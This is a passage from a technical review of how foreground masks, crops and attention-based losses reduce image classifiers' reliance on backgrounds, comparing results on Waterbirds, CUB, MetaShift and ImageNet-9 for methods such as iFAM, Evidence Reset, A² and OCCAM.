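| ViT-B, frozen | 76.6% | 76.6% | 86.9% |
| ViT-B, fine-tuned | 68.4% | 74.8% | 88.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B, frozen | 66.0% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B, fine-tuned | 76.2% | 78.4% | 87.0% |

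Without masks, fine-tuning the transformer lowered its accuracy on images with replaced backgrounds by about 8 points. Its accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs rose slightly, from 89.2% to 89.4%, so a standard test would not have revealed the drop. Aniraj and colleagues conclude that the transformer had overfitted to backgrounds in the training set. Early masking removed the background, so the transformer could not overfit to it, and fine-tuning improved accuracy on both test sets.

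Fine-tuning without masks can also help. It raised ConvNeXt's accuracy on images with replaced backgrounds by about 10 points. Aniraj and colleagues later found that fine-tuning DINOv2 on the ordinary Waterbirds task, which has only two classes, raised worst-group accuracy from 88.5% to 95.8%. A network may memorise backgrounds more easily when it has to name 200 species from about 30 photographs of each.

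Late masking had no effect on the frozen transformer but raised the frozen ConvNeXt by 12 points. This fits the mixing explanation. A convolution combines only nearby positions, so the features at the bird's position stay more local than in a transformer. The two backbones also differed in pretraining and image size, so architecture may not be the only cause.

The disadvantage of late masking also depends on which tokens the classification head receives. The table's transformer results are for a head that received both the class token and the average of the patch tokens. The next table compares this head with heads that received only one of the two, again with fine-tuning and on replaced backgrounds.

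| Input to the head | No masks | Late masking | Early masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 71.4% | 80.5% | 88.6% |
| Patch tokens | 67.7% | 84.5% | 89.2% |
| Both | 68.4% | 74.8% | 88.8% |

With patch tokens alone, the gap between early and late masking shrinks from 14 points to less than 5. A late mask over positions can't remove the background information that the class token has collected. That doesn't explain why the head with both inputs did worse than the head with the class token alone, so the 74.8% may partly reflect chance variation in training. The 2025 paper states that late masking levels off at around 76% on this test, even with an ideal mask, but the 84.5% result shows that this isn't a general limit.

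Late masking gave higher accuracy than early masking in one case, where the transformer was frozen and the head read only patch tokens. Accuracy was 24.7% without masks, 66.4% with early masking and 71.6% with late masking. A plausible reason is that early masking leaves black patches in the average that the head receives, while late masking sets those positions to zero.

Aniraj and colleagues also applied the mask one stage before the end of ConvNeXt, which processes an image in four stages. They fine-tuned each network with its mask in place.

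| Network | After the last stage | After the second-last stage | At the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-S | 77.2% | 81.2% | 88.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 78.4% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 79.4% | 79.7% | 88.2% |

Accuracy on replaced backgrounds rose whenever the mask moved closer to the input, but most of the improvement came from the final move to the input. For the largest network, masking one stage earlier gained 0.3 points, and masking at the input gained another 8.5. The experiment doesn't show where in the first three stages the rest of the accuracy loss occurs. The researchers could not find stable training settings for the same test in a transformer.

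### Following the background through the layers

In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) examined this at a much finer scale. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 vision transformer on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, then froze both networks. They paired each image with a reference image that has the same foreground but lacks the original background cue. On Waterbirds, the reference shows the same bird against the opposite kind of background, such as a lake instead of a forest.

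Both images pass through the network separately. At a chosen layer l, the researchers replace the features at the background positions with those from the reference image:

h̃ₗ = (1 − Bₗ) ⊙ hₗ⁺ + Bₗ ⊙ hₗ⁻.

Here hₗ⁺ contains the features of the original image, hₗ⁻ those of the reference, and Bₗ is 1 at background positions and 0 elsewhere. The rest of the network then runs on h̃ₗ. Wang and Lu repeat this at 17 points in the ResNet and 13 in the transformer, each time starting from the unaltered features.

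They measure two things at each layer. Locality, Lₗ, is the share of the difference between hₗ⁺ and hₗ⁻ that lies at the background positions. Withdrawability, Wₗ, is the share of the background's effect that the replacement can still undo:

Wₗ = (z − z̃ₗ) / (z − z⁻).

Here z is the score for the original image, z⁻ the score for the reference, and z̃ₗ the score after the replacement at layer l, all for the class the network predicted from the original image. Suppose the score for "landbird" is 6 with a forest background and 2 with a lake. If replacing the background features at an early layer lowers the score to 2.4, Wₗ is 0.9, so the replacement has removed nearly all of the forest's effect. If the same replacement at a deep layer lowers the score only to 5.6, Wₗ is 0.1.

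Across the four combinations of network and dataset, locality dropped to half its initial value before withdrawability collapsed in 79.6% to 88.5% of the cases where both happened. At that stage, the background's influence has spread to other positions, but replacing the features at its original location still removes most of it. Later the replacement stops working, which Wang and Lu call lock-in and define as a withdrawability of at most 0.2 at three successive measuring points. Lock-in occurred in 86.2% to 93.1% of cases, typically at 57% to 66% of the network's depth. In the transformer on Waterbirds, 57% corresponds to about the seventh of twelve blocks, whereas late masking acts after the last block.

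These rates cover only the candidate pairs in which the cue clearly mattered, meaning that removing it lowered the class score by at least 0.5. About half of the pairs met this condition.

Some lock-in follows from the method, because Wang and Lu never replace the class token. If the classifier reads only that token, changing the patch tokens after the last block can't affect the answer. But a ResNet has no class token, and lock-in was almost as common there. Replacing a wider region around the cue delayed lock-in but didn't prevent it. The depth also depends on the threshold, with a median of 69% for a threshold of 0.1 and 56% for 0.3. Even after lock-in, changing features at other positions might still remove the cue's influence.

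### Evidence Reset

Wang and Lu use these measurements in a correction method, Evidence Reset, that leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. For each training image, it looks at the layers before lock-in and selects the one with the highest value of

ρₗ = (1 − Lₗ) Wₗ.

A layer with a locality of 0.9 and a withdrawability of 1 scores only 0.1, because the influence has barely spread. A later layer with values of 0.4 and 0.9 scores 0.54. If both values have fallen to 0.2, the score is 0.16, because the replacement has become ineffective.

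A small network takes the image and a background mask and learns to predict either the best layer or that the image should be left unchanged. A second network learns to reconstruct the features that the reference image would have at the background positions, using only the surrounding features. The method therefore needs no reference image at test time, but it still needs a mask, which on Waterbirds was the ground-truth mask.

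The table gives accuracies on Waterbirds, averaged over the two networks.

| Method | Usual backgrounds | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged classifier | 98.1% | 75.8% |
| Background cue removed at the input | 93.0% | 85.7% |
| Reset at the best single layer | 96.9% | 91.4% |
| Evidence Reset | 97.2% | 93.8% |

Choosing a layer for each image improved worst-group accuracy by 2.4 points over the best single layer. Using a badly chosen single layer made a larger difference. With the transformer, resetting every image at 50% of the depth gave 91.8%, compared with 88.5% at 10% and 83.6% at 92%. The comparison with removal at the input is less fair, because the reset network was trained with class labels and matched image pairs, while input removal involved no training.

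Wang and Lu also tested inaccurate masks, and leaving parts of the background uncovered did more harm than covering too much. These results are hard to interpret. Worst-group accuracy with a perfect mask was 85.4% in this test, not 93.8%, and they do not explain the difference. The strongest enlargement was meant to increase the background mask's area by 40%, but if a bird fills 20% of the picture, an increase of 25% already covers the whole bird. The reported worst-group accuracy was still 80.9%.

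### Masking a classifier that never trained on masked images

In Wang and Lu's experiments, removing the background cue at the input lowered accuracy on usual backgrounds from 98.1% to 93.0%. This seems to conflict with the results on CUB, where early masking raised the fine-tuned transformer's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 89.4% to 91.4%. The main difference is that Wang and Lu edited the images given to a fixed classifier, while the early-masked classifiers had trained on masked images.

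In 2023, Aniraj and colleagues isolated this effect. They trained classification heads on frozen backbones, using either whole or masked images, and tested each head on both. The table gives accuracy on birds with their original backgrounds.

| Backbone | Training images | Tested on whole images | Tested on masked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | whole | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | masked | 84.4% | 85.7% |
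| ViT-B | whole | 89.2% | 87.7% |
| ViT-B | masked | 88.4% | 90.1% |

Masking only at test time lowered the ConvNeXt's accuracy by more than 10 points, and training the head on masked images recovered most of that loss. The transformer was much less sensitive to the change. On replaced backgrounds, masking only at test time raised the ConvNeXt's accuracy from 66.0% to 68.5% and the transformer's from about 76.6% to 83.0%. Masking the training images as well raised these to 80.1% and 86.9%.

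Wang and Lu replace the background with one of the opposite kind, so a landbird in a forest ends up in front of a lake. Like other scene swaps, this adds misleading evidence as well as removing helpful evidence. A landbird in front of a lake ends up in a forest, so some of the improvement in the worst group may come from the helpful new background. The fall to 93.0% and the rise to 85.7% are therefore poor estimates of the effect of deleting the background.

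Masking images can reduce accuracy more when the classifier is fixed. Zawish and Davy (*When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, 2026) blacked out the background using label-free masks and kept only half of the patch tokens, without retraining the CLIP model. Relative to the unaltered model, worst-group accuracy rose by 82.5% on UrbanCars and 25.6% on Waterbirds, but fell by 70.0% on ImageNet-9 and 39.7% on MetaShift. Average accuracy over eight datasets dropped from 79.9% to 48.2%.

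Discarding half the tokens probably wasn't the main cause of the losses, since a standard method that did so without masking kept average accuracy at 79.7%. The masks are a more likely cause. They were made by grouping similar patches and choosing one group as the object, and a wrong choice deletes the object and leaves the background. The losses may therefore come from bad masks as well as the model's lack of training on masked images.

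## How much robustness masks from different sources add

A classifier with a mask may be more robust than one without it for reasons unrelated to the mask, such as a better pretrained backbone. To isolate the mask's contribution, researchers have to compare two classifiers that share a backbone and a training procedure:

gain from the mask = WGA(backbone with mask) − WGA(same backbone without mask).

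Comparing a masked DINOv2 model with an ordinary ResNet-50 would credit the mask with everything that DINOv2 learned in pretraining.

### One backbone, several masks

The iFAM experiments come closest to a full comparison of this kind. *Inherently Faithful Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the iFAM paper, compares several kinds of mask on Waterbirds. All the masked classifiers in the table are built on DINOv2 transformers of the same size, ViT-B.

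| Classifier | Mask | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | none | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| ViT-B, ordinary training | none | 95.0% | 80.7% |
| DINOv2, frozen | none | 95.9% | 88.5% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | none | 98.6% | 95.8% |
| DINOv2, late masking | FOUND | 95.3% | 83.3% |
| DINOv2, early masking | FOUND | 98.6% | 95.2% |
| iFAM, eight parts | learned from class labels | 99.0% | 97.0% |
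| DINOv2, late masking | ground truth | 95.7% | 84.0% |
| DINOv2, early masking | ground truth | 99.2% | 97.2% |

Fine-tuned DINOv2 without a mask scored 95.8% in the worst group, and early masking with FOUND's maps scored 95.2%. The fixed saliency map therefore added nothing here, but it probably did no harm either. The worst group is usually waterbirds on land, which has 642 test images, so the 0.6-point difference is about four images and is smaller than the standard error of about 0.8 points for an accuracy near 96%.

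Even ground-truth masks raised the accuracy of fine-tuned DINOv2 by only 1.4 points, though this cut its error rate by a third, from 4.2% to 2.8%. Switching from the ordinary ViT-B to fine-tuned DINOv2 had already cut the error rate by nearly four-fifths, from 19.3% to 4.2%, without any mask. Another method without masks, which applies principal component analysis to DINOv2's features, reached 94.0% accuracy.

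The source of the mask also mattered less than where it was applied. With late masking, which lets background information mix into the foreground tokens before they are masked, ground-truth masks scored only 0.7 points higher than FOUND's, and both scored lower than frozen DINOv2 without a mask.

iFAM came within 0.2 points of the ground-truth masks, but only when it divided the bird into enough parts. With a single part it scored 95.8%, the same as fine-tuned DINOv2 without a mask. With four parts it scored 96.4%, and with eight or sixteen 97.0%.

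### How iFAM learns its mask

iFAM's first stage is PDiscoFormer, an earlier method from the same team that finds object parts without part annotations. It divides the image into K foreground parts and one background region. Each part has a prototype, a learned vector that represents a recurring piece of the object, such as a bird's head or wing. Patch i gets a weight aᵢₖ for each region k, depending on how similar its features are to the prototypes, and its weights sum to 1. The patch is passed on to the second stage if its largest weight belongs to a part:

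sᵢ = 1 if argmaxₖ aᵢₖ is a foreground part, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose K is 2 and a patch on the wing has weights of 0.1 for the head, 0.7 for the wing and 0.2 for the background. The patch counts as foreground. iFAM merges all the parts into one binary mask, so the second transformer doesn't receive the part labels.

Both stages train together, using only the class labels and some assumptions about parts, such as that different parts should have different prototypes and that the background is more likely to lie near the edge of the image. Most of the first transformer stays frozen, while the second is fully fine-tuned. The second stage's classification error also adjusts the prototypes, which moves the mask towards regions that help identify the class. During training, iFAM randomly drops 30% of the parts so that the classifier can't depend on a single one.

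Learning a mask from class labels is risky when the background predicts the label. On Waterbirds, for example, a mask that selected the water would also reduce the training error. The assumption about image edges makes such a mask less likely, as does PDiscoFormer's tendency to assign as much of the image as possible to the background.

A subtler risk is that the mask's shape could reveal the class. The first stage receives the whole image, so it could learn to keep only the bird's head whenever the background is water. The second stage could then infer the background from the shape alone. Aniraj and colleagues describe this problem in earlier methods that train a selector and a classifier together. iFAM's high worst-group accuracy suggests that neither problem was severe on Waterbirds.

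### Real photographs and finer classes

The learned mask had a larger advantage on MetaShift's photographs of cats and dogs.

| Classifier | Worst group |
|---|---|
| ViT-B, ordinary training | 62.5% |
| DINOv2, frozen | 72.6% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 76.8% |
| DINOv2, early masking with FOUND | 77.1% |
| iFAM, one part | 86.9% |
| iFAM, two parts | 86.3% |
| iFAM, four parts | 88.6% |
| iFAM, eight parts | 78.8% |

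FOUND's maps again made almost no difference compared with fine-tuning alone, but iFAM gained up to 11.8 points. A likely reason is that Waterbirds has one bird pasted onto each scene, while a photograph of a cat may also contain a sofa, a person and a lamp. FOUND's maps don't depend on the task of telling cats from dogs, so they may include the sofa. iFAM can learn to leave the sofa out, at least if the training data favor doing so. PDiscoFormer alone, which uses late masking, reached 83.6% with eight parts, compared with 73.5% for late masking with FOUND, which also suggests that learning which regions to keep helped.

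However, the size of this advantage is uncertain. The 88.6% is the best of four settings, and most of the gain disappeared with eight parts. *A²* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) reran iFAM as a baseline and got similar results on Waterbirds (96.0% with four parts and 96.1% with eight) but only 72.1% and 73.5% on cats and dogs, though it may have split the photographs differently. It also tested linear classifiers on frozen DINOv2 features without masks, which scored 56.0% with the small ViT-S and 76.8% with the giant ViT-G. A ViT-B would presumably score between these, so the rerun doesn't clearly show a gain from iFAM's mask.

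The 200-species test leaves much more room for improvement than ordinary Waterbirds. On replaced backgrounds, iFAM reached 86.2% without mask annotations. Fine-tuned DINOv2 scored 68.4% without a mask and 88.8% with early masking using Mask2Former's masks, so iFAM achieved 87% of the gain from those masks. Frozen DINOv2 scored 76.6% without a mask, so iFAM's advantage over it is smaller.

iFAM's masks were much less accurate than the segmenter's, whose IoU on these images was about 85%.

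| Parts | IoU of iFAM's masks | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63.7% | 86.1% |
| 8 | 68.6% | 86.2% |
| 16 | 70.2% | 86.2% |

Improving the IoU by 6.5 points hardly changed the accuracy, so which patches are wrong may matter more than how many. On the replaced backgrounds, iFAM sometimes assigned background objects to bird parts. When Aniraj and colleagues discarded patches that were unusually far from their part's prototype, the IoU with sixteen parts rose by only 2.7 points, but accuracy rose from 86.2% to 87.3%. Including a strip of grass around the bird probably hurts accuracy less than including a separate object that the classifier can mistake for part of the bird.

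More accurate masks can still help. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tested four kinds of mask in a method that trains on composite images of birds and new backgrounds. Ground-truth masks gave the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 91.8%, ahead of masks enlarged by 15 pixels, masks shrunk by 21 pixels and rectangular boxes.

### Pretraining and the background gap

DINOv2's pretraining did not reduce background reliance on ImageNet-9 as it did on Waterbirds. The classifiers in the table cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes and do not use masks.

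| Classifier | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.0% | 84.6% | 5.4 points |
| ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels | 92.4% | 87.9% | 4.6 points |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 93.1% | 87.1% | 6.0 points |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 95.5% | 90.2% | 5.3 points |

The DINOv2 model was slightly more accurate than the ViT-B of the same size trained on labels when backgrounds matched, and slightly less accurate when they were random. Pretraining can improve the features for both objects and scenes, and which improvement matters more may depend on the dataset. For example, a ViT-B has to make fine distinctions between birds on Waterbirds but only has to identify a broad class on ImageNet-9.

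iFAM reduced the gap to 2.4 points with a single foreground part. Aniraj and colleagues used one part because classes as different as fish and vehicles have no parts in common. The reduction from 6.0 to 2.4 points may not be entirely due to the mask. The researchers evaluated public weights for the baselines where they could, so the DINOv2 baseline was probably frozen, while iFAM fine-tuned its second transformer on ImageNet. A fairer baseline would be DINOv2 fine-tuned in the same way without a mask. The ablations on MetaShift show why this matters, since freezing iFAM's second transformer cost 3.6 points there.

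### Crops from an attention map

Rammohan and colleagues keep the backbone frozen both with and without the foreground map, so fine-tuning can't explain the difference. Their method, A², uses crops instead of masks. A DINOv2 ViT-S produces an attention map, averaged over the heads of its last layer. A² selects the 64 × 64 pixel square that contains the most attention, then the 32 × 32 pixel square with the most attention among those that don't overlap the first. It enlarges both crops to 224 × 224 pixels, and a frozen DINOv2 model turns each into a vector. A linear classifier predicts the label from both vectors.

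The table compares this with a linear classifier on the whole image. It lists worst-group accuracy for every dataset except MetaShift Animals, for which it lists accuracy on the worst of eight classes. Rammohan and colleagues created MetaShift Animals, and its training and test images show the animals in entirely different contexts.

| Dataset | ViT-S, whole image | ViT-S, crops | ViT-G, whole image | ViT-G, crops |
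|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.7% | 80.4% | 92.8% | 95.3% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 71.7% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 79.9% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 25.0% | 58.1% | 52.4% | 64.6% |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | 56.0% | 68.3% | 76.8% | 76.6% |
| MetaShift Animals | 63.2% | 67.0% | 75.9% | 70.8% |

The crops improved the small model (ViT-S) by 13.1 points on average and the giant model (ViT-G) by only 2.3. On Waterbirds, replacing ViT-S with ViT-G gained 20.1 points without crops, more than twice what the crops added to ViT-S. On the two MetaShift tests, ViT-G did the same or worse with crops. If the input is 224 pixels wide, the larger crop covers only 8% of the image, so it may miss parts of the animal that ViT-G could have used.

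Enlarging a crop also shows the bird in more detail, so the gains combine the effects of removing the background and magnifying the bird. To test the choice of location separately, Rammohan and colleagues compared different ways of placing crops of the same sizes, using ViT-G to encode them.

| Location of the crops | Spawrious, one-to-one | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| No crops | 77.7% | 92.8% |
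| Random | 25.9% | 47.4% |
| Centre of the image | 43.5% | 86.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 49.2% | 62.9% |
| ViT-G attention | 73.8% | 89.9% |
| ViT-S attention | 79.9% | 94.4% |
| Centre of the true bounding box | not tested | 93.8% |

Random crops lowered accuracy on Waterbirds by 45 points, so magnification alone clearly doesn't help. Attention from ViT-S was as good as the bird's true position. Cropping at the centre also worked fairly well on Waterbirds, because most of the birds are near the middle. A method can therefore do well on this dataset partly by favouring the centre of the image, which is much less useful on Spawrious.

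Crops based on Grad-CAM attribution maps did far worse than crops based on DINOv2's attention, and on Waterbirds they did even worse than centre crops. This is likely because an attribution map highlights whatever the classifier relies on, even if that is the lake behind the bird.

The larger model gave worse crops, and Rammohan and colleagues found the same pattern in five families of self-supervised transformers. In DINOv3, the smallest model placed 76.7% of its attention inside the birds' bounding boxes on Waterbirds, compared with 57.7% for the model with 6.7 billion weights. In a giant DINOv2 model with registers, attention located the bird best in block 32 of 40. After that, the class token attended more to the registers and less to the patches. A good backbone for classification is therefore not necessarily a good source of maps, and using a small model for the map and a large one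 for the features can work better than using the large one for both.

Rammohan and colleagues also argue that iFAM overfits to centred birds. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 100.0% on the 1% of test images with the most centred birds to 81.8% on the 1% with the least centred, while A²'s fell from 83.3% to 72.7%. But iFAM was more accurate than A² on both sets, and each set has only about 58 images, divided among four groups. The two off-centre scores match 9 and 8 correct answers out of 11, so the methods could differ by only one image there.

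Their claim that pretrained attention generalises better than iFAM under stronger shifts has a similar weakness. On MetaShift Animals, A² scored 70.8% and iFAM 68.8%, but A² used ViT-G, which has about 13 times as many weights as iFAM's ViT-B. ViT-G on whole images did better than either. On the many-to-many version of Spawrious, iFAM scored up to 72.4% and A² 64.6%, despite iFAM's smaller backbone.

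### OCCAM

Rubinstein and colleagues designed their OCCAM procedure, which they also used to reanalyse CounterAnimal, to separate the problem of outlining objects from the problem of choosing the right one. It needs no training and has four steps:

1. A mask model divides the image into regions.
2. OCCAM cuts out each region, puts it on a grey background and enlarges it to fill the frame.
3. A CLIP model classifies every cut-out region.
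4. A scoring rule selects one region, and its predicted class becomes the answer for the whole image.

OCCAM discards very small or fragmented regions before the third step. It also discards any region that covers at least six of eight points along the edge of the image (the four corners and the midpoints of the sides), because such a region is probably background.

Rubinstein and colleagues compared two mask models. FT-Dinosaur learns to divide an image into five regions by reconstructing DINO's features, without human-made masks. HQES was trained on detailed human-made masks and draws much better outlines. On a test set of synthetic scenes with many objects, its masks had an average best overlap of 63.8% with the true ones, compared with 29.9% for FT-Dinosaur.

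They also compared two ways of choosing the region. One uses the true label y and selects the region to which CLIP gives the highest probability of y. This isn't possible in practice, because a classifier doesn't know the answer in advance, but it gives a rough idea of what would happen with a good choice. The other way doesn't use the label. Five CLIP models classify each region, and OCCAM calculates the average entropy of their predictions,

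H̄ = −(1/5) Σₘ Σ_c pₘ(c) ln pₘ(c),

where pₘ(c) is the probability that model m gives to class c. Low entropy means that the models are confident. The idea is that they should be more confident about a bird than about a piece of forest, so the region with the lowest entropy should be the object.

The table shows results for CLIP ViT-L/14, with worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and UrbanCars and plain accuracy for the other datasets. ImageNet-D consists of generated images of objects in unexpected places, such as plates in a swimming pool.

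| Masks | Region chosen by | Waterbirds | ImageNet-9 Mixed-Rand | UrbanCars | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 83.6% | 91.9% | 87.2% | 17.6% |
| FT-Dinosaur | entropy | 83.8% | 84.0% | 95.2% | 52.4% |
| FT-Dinosaur | true label | 92.1% | 93.8% | 98.4% | 57.7% |
| HQES | entropy | 86.8% | 88.6% | 95.2% | 60.4% |
| HQES | true label | 96.0% | 95.2% | 100.0% | 68.0% |

Choosing FT-Dinosaur masks with the true label improved accuracy on Waterbirds by 8.5 points, but choosing them by entropy improved it by only 0.2. On Mixed-Rand, choosing by entropy lowered accuracy by 7.9 points for FT-Dinosaur and 3.3 for HQES compared with using no mask. Results on UrbanCars and ImageNet-D show that choosing without the label can still help a great deal when the surroundings are misleading enough.

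Comparing rows that differ only in the masks' outlines, or only in how the region was chosen, separates the two effects. On Waterbirds, the better outlines of HQES added 3.0 points when regions were chosen by entropy and 3.9 when they were chosen by the true label. Choosing by the true label instead of entropy added 8.3 points with FT-Dinosaur masks and 9.2 with HQES masks. The choice of region also added more than the outlines on Mixed-Rand. On ImageNet-D, the outlines added more, at 8.0 to 10.3 points compared with 5.3 to 7.6 for the choice of region.

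The gain from a mask also depends largely on how many errors the backbone makes because of the background, so a large gain on a weak backbone may not carry over to a strong one. On Waterbirds, ground-truth masks raised CLIP ViT-L/14's accuracy by 13.1 points, from 83.6% to 96.7%. Fine-tuned DINOv2 reached almost the same accuracy with ground-truth masks, but gained only 1.4 points from them. A weaker CLIP model, a ResNet-50, went from 72.9% to 92.5% with HQES masks and the true label.

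### How the true label flatters the results

Selecting a region by the true label can produce high accuracy even when neither the masks nor the classifier contains any useful information. Suppose there are two classes and five regions, and the classifier guesses at random on each region. The rule picks the region with the highest probability for the correct class, so the answer is right whenever at least one of the five guesses is right. That happens with probability 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%.

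CLIP's predictions for the regions are not random, and Rubinstein and colleagues checked for this bias on Waterbirds. The rule chose something other than the bird in only five of 100 sampled images. Ground-truth masks also gave slightly higher accuracy (96.7%) than HQES masks chosen by the true label (96.0%). The inflation is therefore probably small on Waterbirds. This check doesn't cover the other datasets, and the perfect score on UrbanCars, which also has two classes, could be partly due to the rule.

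### Choosing a region without the label

DINO-based methods that return one map, such as FOUND and TokenCut, avoid explicitly choosing an object by assuming that the most prominent one is right. This implicit choice is still a source of error. *Ensemble Foreground Management for Unsupervised Object Discovery* (2025) points out that it is hard to tell without ground truth whether a discovered region is part of the foreground.

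Choosing a mask by classifier confidence alone can give worse results than using no mask. When Rubinstein and colleagues chose the HQES region with the highest class probability, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 78.6%, five points below CLIP without masks. CLIP has to choose among 200 bird species even when a region contains no bird. A piece of lake may match "mallard" much better than any other species, so CLIP can be confident about the wrong region because it associates water with waterbirds, which is the association the mask was meant to remove.

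A scoring rule can also be good at comparing two regions and still often fail to rank the object first. Rubinstein and colleagues tested the rules on ImageNet using AUROC, the probability that a random foreground region scores better than a random background region. Entropy reached 89.6% and the true label 90.1%. But OCCAM needs the object to score better than every other region in the image. If the object had an independent 90% chance of beating each of five other regions, it would beat all of them only 59% of the time.

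The two rules also fail differently. When entropy selects the wrong region, the models may be confidently wrong about it. When the true label selects the wrong region, CLIP still associates that region strongly with the correct answer, so the mistake often does no harm. This could explain why rules with nearly equal AUROC gave such different classification results.

Using the mask only as a hint, as AlphaCLIP does, reduces the harm from choosing a bad mask. On Mixed-Rand, FT-Dinosaur masks chosen by entropy left AlphaCLIP's accuracy almost unchanged (90.3%, compared with 90.2% without a mask). The same masks lowered ordinary CLIP's accuracy by 7.9 points when OCCAM cut out the chosen region. But AlphaCLIP also benefits less from a good mask. On Waterbirds, HQES masks chosen by the true label raised AlphaCLIP's accuracy from 79.8% to 89.1%, whereas ordinary CLIP reached 96.0%.

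A classifier can also combine the regions instead of choosing one. Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, used SAM to outline regions that match a list of visual concepts. Their model scores each region for each class and learns how much weight to give it. If gᵢ,y is the score of region i for class y, the total is

ℓ_y = Σᵢ αᵢ,y gᵢ,y,

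where the weights αᵢ,y sum to 1 for each class. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 71.3% with learned weights, 66.5% with equal weights and 68.7% when the model treated the whole image as a single region. Dividing the image into regions was thus harmful without a good way to weight them, and learning the weights gave an advantage of only 2.6 points over the whole image.

The model learned these weights from the same biased data as the rest of the classifier, so training did little to make it ignore the water completely. On a sample of 1,000 test images, keeping only the foreground raised worst-group accuracy from 70.5% to 78.1%, while keeping only the background lowered it to 30.3%. The learned weights had therefore left a good deal of harmful background evidence in the prediction.

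Another way to choose is to combine the classifier's confidence with a separate judgement of whether a region contains an object. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, use a detector called OWLv2, which proposes boxes and gives each an objectness score wₖ. If the classifier's confidence in its best class for box k is pₖ, the method selects

k̂ = argmaxₖ wₖpₖ.

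Suppose the classifier is 99% confident that a patch of lake shows a mallard and 70% confident that a nearby bird is a sparrow. Confidence alone would select the lake. If the objectness scores are 0.2 for the lake and 0.8 for the bird, multiplying confidence by objectness gives 0.20 and 0.56, so the method selects the bird. The objectness score doesn't depend on the classifier's list of classes, so it can correct some of the classifier's mistakes. But when an image contains two clear objects, the score doesn't indicate which one the label names, so the choice again depends on the classifier.

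The method can also reject the selected box. It uses that box's answer only if wₖ̂pₖ̂ is larger than w₁p_F, where w₁ is the highest objectness score among the boxes and p_F is the classifier's confidence for the whole image. In the example, w₁ is 0.8, so with a whole-image confidence of 60%, w₁p_F is 0.48 and the method uses the answer from the bird's box. At 90%, w₁p_F is 0.72 and the method uses the answer for the whole image, even if that confidence comes from the lake.

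Janouskova and colleagues found that applying the classifier to only the selected boxes, without further training, improved accuracy on several datasets with unusual backgrounds but reduced it on ordinary photographs. Combining the boxes with the whole image restored accuracy on ordinary photographs and kept most of the gain on the datasets with unusual backgrounds.

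## Training the classifier to base its decision on the foreground

The methods described so far need a foreground map for every test image, and a bad map can delete the object. Other methods use the map only during training. The classifier still receives the whole image, but an extra term in the loss penalises it for depending on background pixels. After training, it needs no map and runs as fast as a classifier trained without the penalty. However, the penalty only discourages reliance on the background, whereas early masking prevents most of it.

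### Gradients on background pixels

The earliest of these methods build the penalty from gradients, the quantity behind Simonyan and colleagues' class saliency maps. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) compare two of them in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), from 2017, adds

λ Σᵢ [(1 − mᵢ) ∂(Σₖ ln qₖ)/∂xᵢ]²

to the usual loss. Here mᵢ is the mask's value at pixel i, qₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. GradMask, from 2019, is similar but handles only two classes and uses the gradient of the difference between their scores.

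A gradient describes only the effect of a small change. Suppose the score for "cow" rises with the amount of grass until grass fills a quarter of the picture, then stays flat. In a picture that is half grass, the gradient on the grass is zero, and so is the penalty, even though removing all the grass would lower the score.

### Three losses on a relevance map

Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, replace the pixel gradients with an attribution map designed for transformers. In each layer, they multiply the attention weights A by the gradient of the class score with respect to those weights, set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

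Ā = mean over heads of max(0, ∇A ⊙ A).

An attention weight counts only if it is large and increasing it would raise the score. The matrix R starts as the identity, and each layer in turn updates it to R + ĀR. The class token's row of R gives a relevance Rᵢ for every patch i.

Fine-tuning changes the network so that this map resembles the foreground mask. Leaving out a constant that has no effect on training, the losses for an image with N patches are

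L_bg = (1/N) Σ_{i in background} Rᵢ²,

L_fg = (1/N) Σ_{i in foreground} (1 − Rᵢ)²,

L_conf = −ln q_ĉ,

where ĉ is the class that the network currently predicts. The total is

L = 0.8 (2 L_bg + 0.3 L_fg) + 0.2 L_conf.

Suppose two cow patches have relevances of 0.6 and 0.2, and two grass patches have 0.9 and 0.1. The background loss L_bg is then 0.205 and the foreground loss L_fg is 0.200, but after weighting they contribute 0.33 and 0.05 to the total loss. Chefer and colleagues keep the foreground weight low because a relevance of 1 everywhere on the object would stop the network from concentrating on the object's distinctive parts. They also found that too much relevance on the background was a more common fault than too little on the object.

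The confidence loss keeps the classifier close to its original answers. It needs no labels, but it strengthens wrong predictions. Replacing it with the usual loss on the true label preserved ImageNet accuracy better but often gave smaller gains elsewhere. With the true label, the ViT-B network's accuracy was 81.7% on ImageNet and 21.5% on the harder test set ImageNet-A, compared with 80.3% and 24.1% with the confidence loss.

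### What 1,500 images changed

Chefer and colleagues fine-tuned seven ImageNet classifiers on 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes. They used either human masks or masks from TokenCut, which splits a graph of DINO patch similarities. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Test set | Contents | Human masks | TokenCut masks |
|---|---|---|---|
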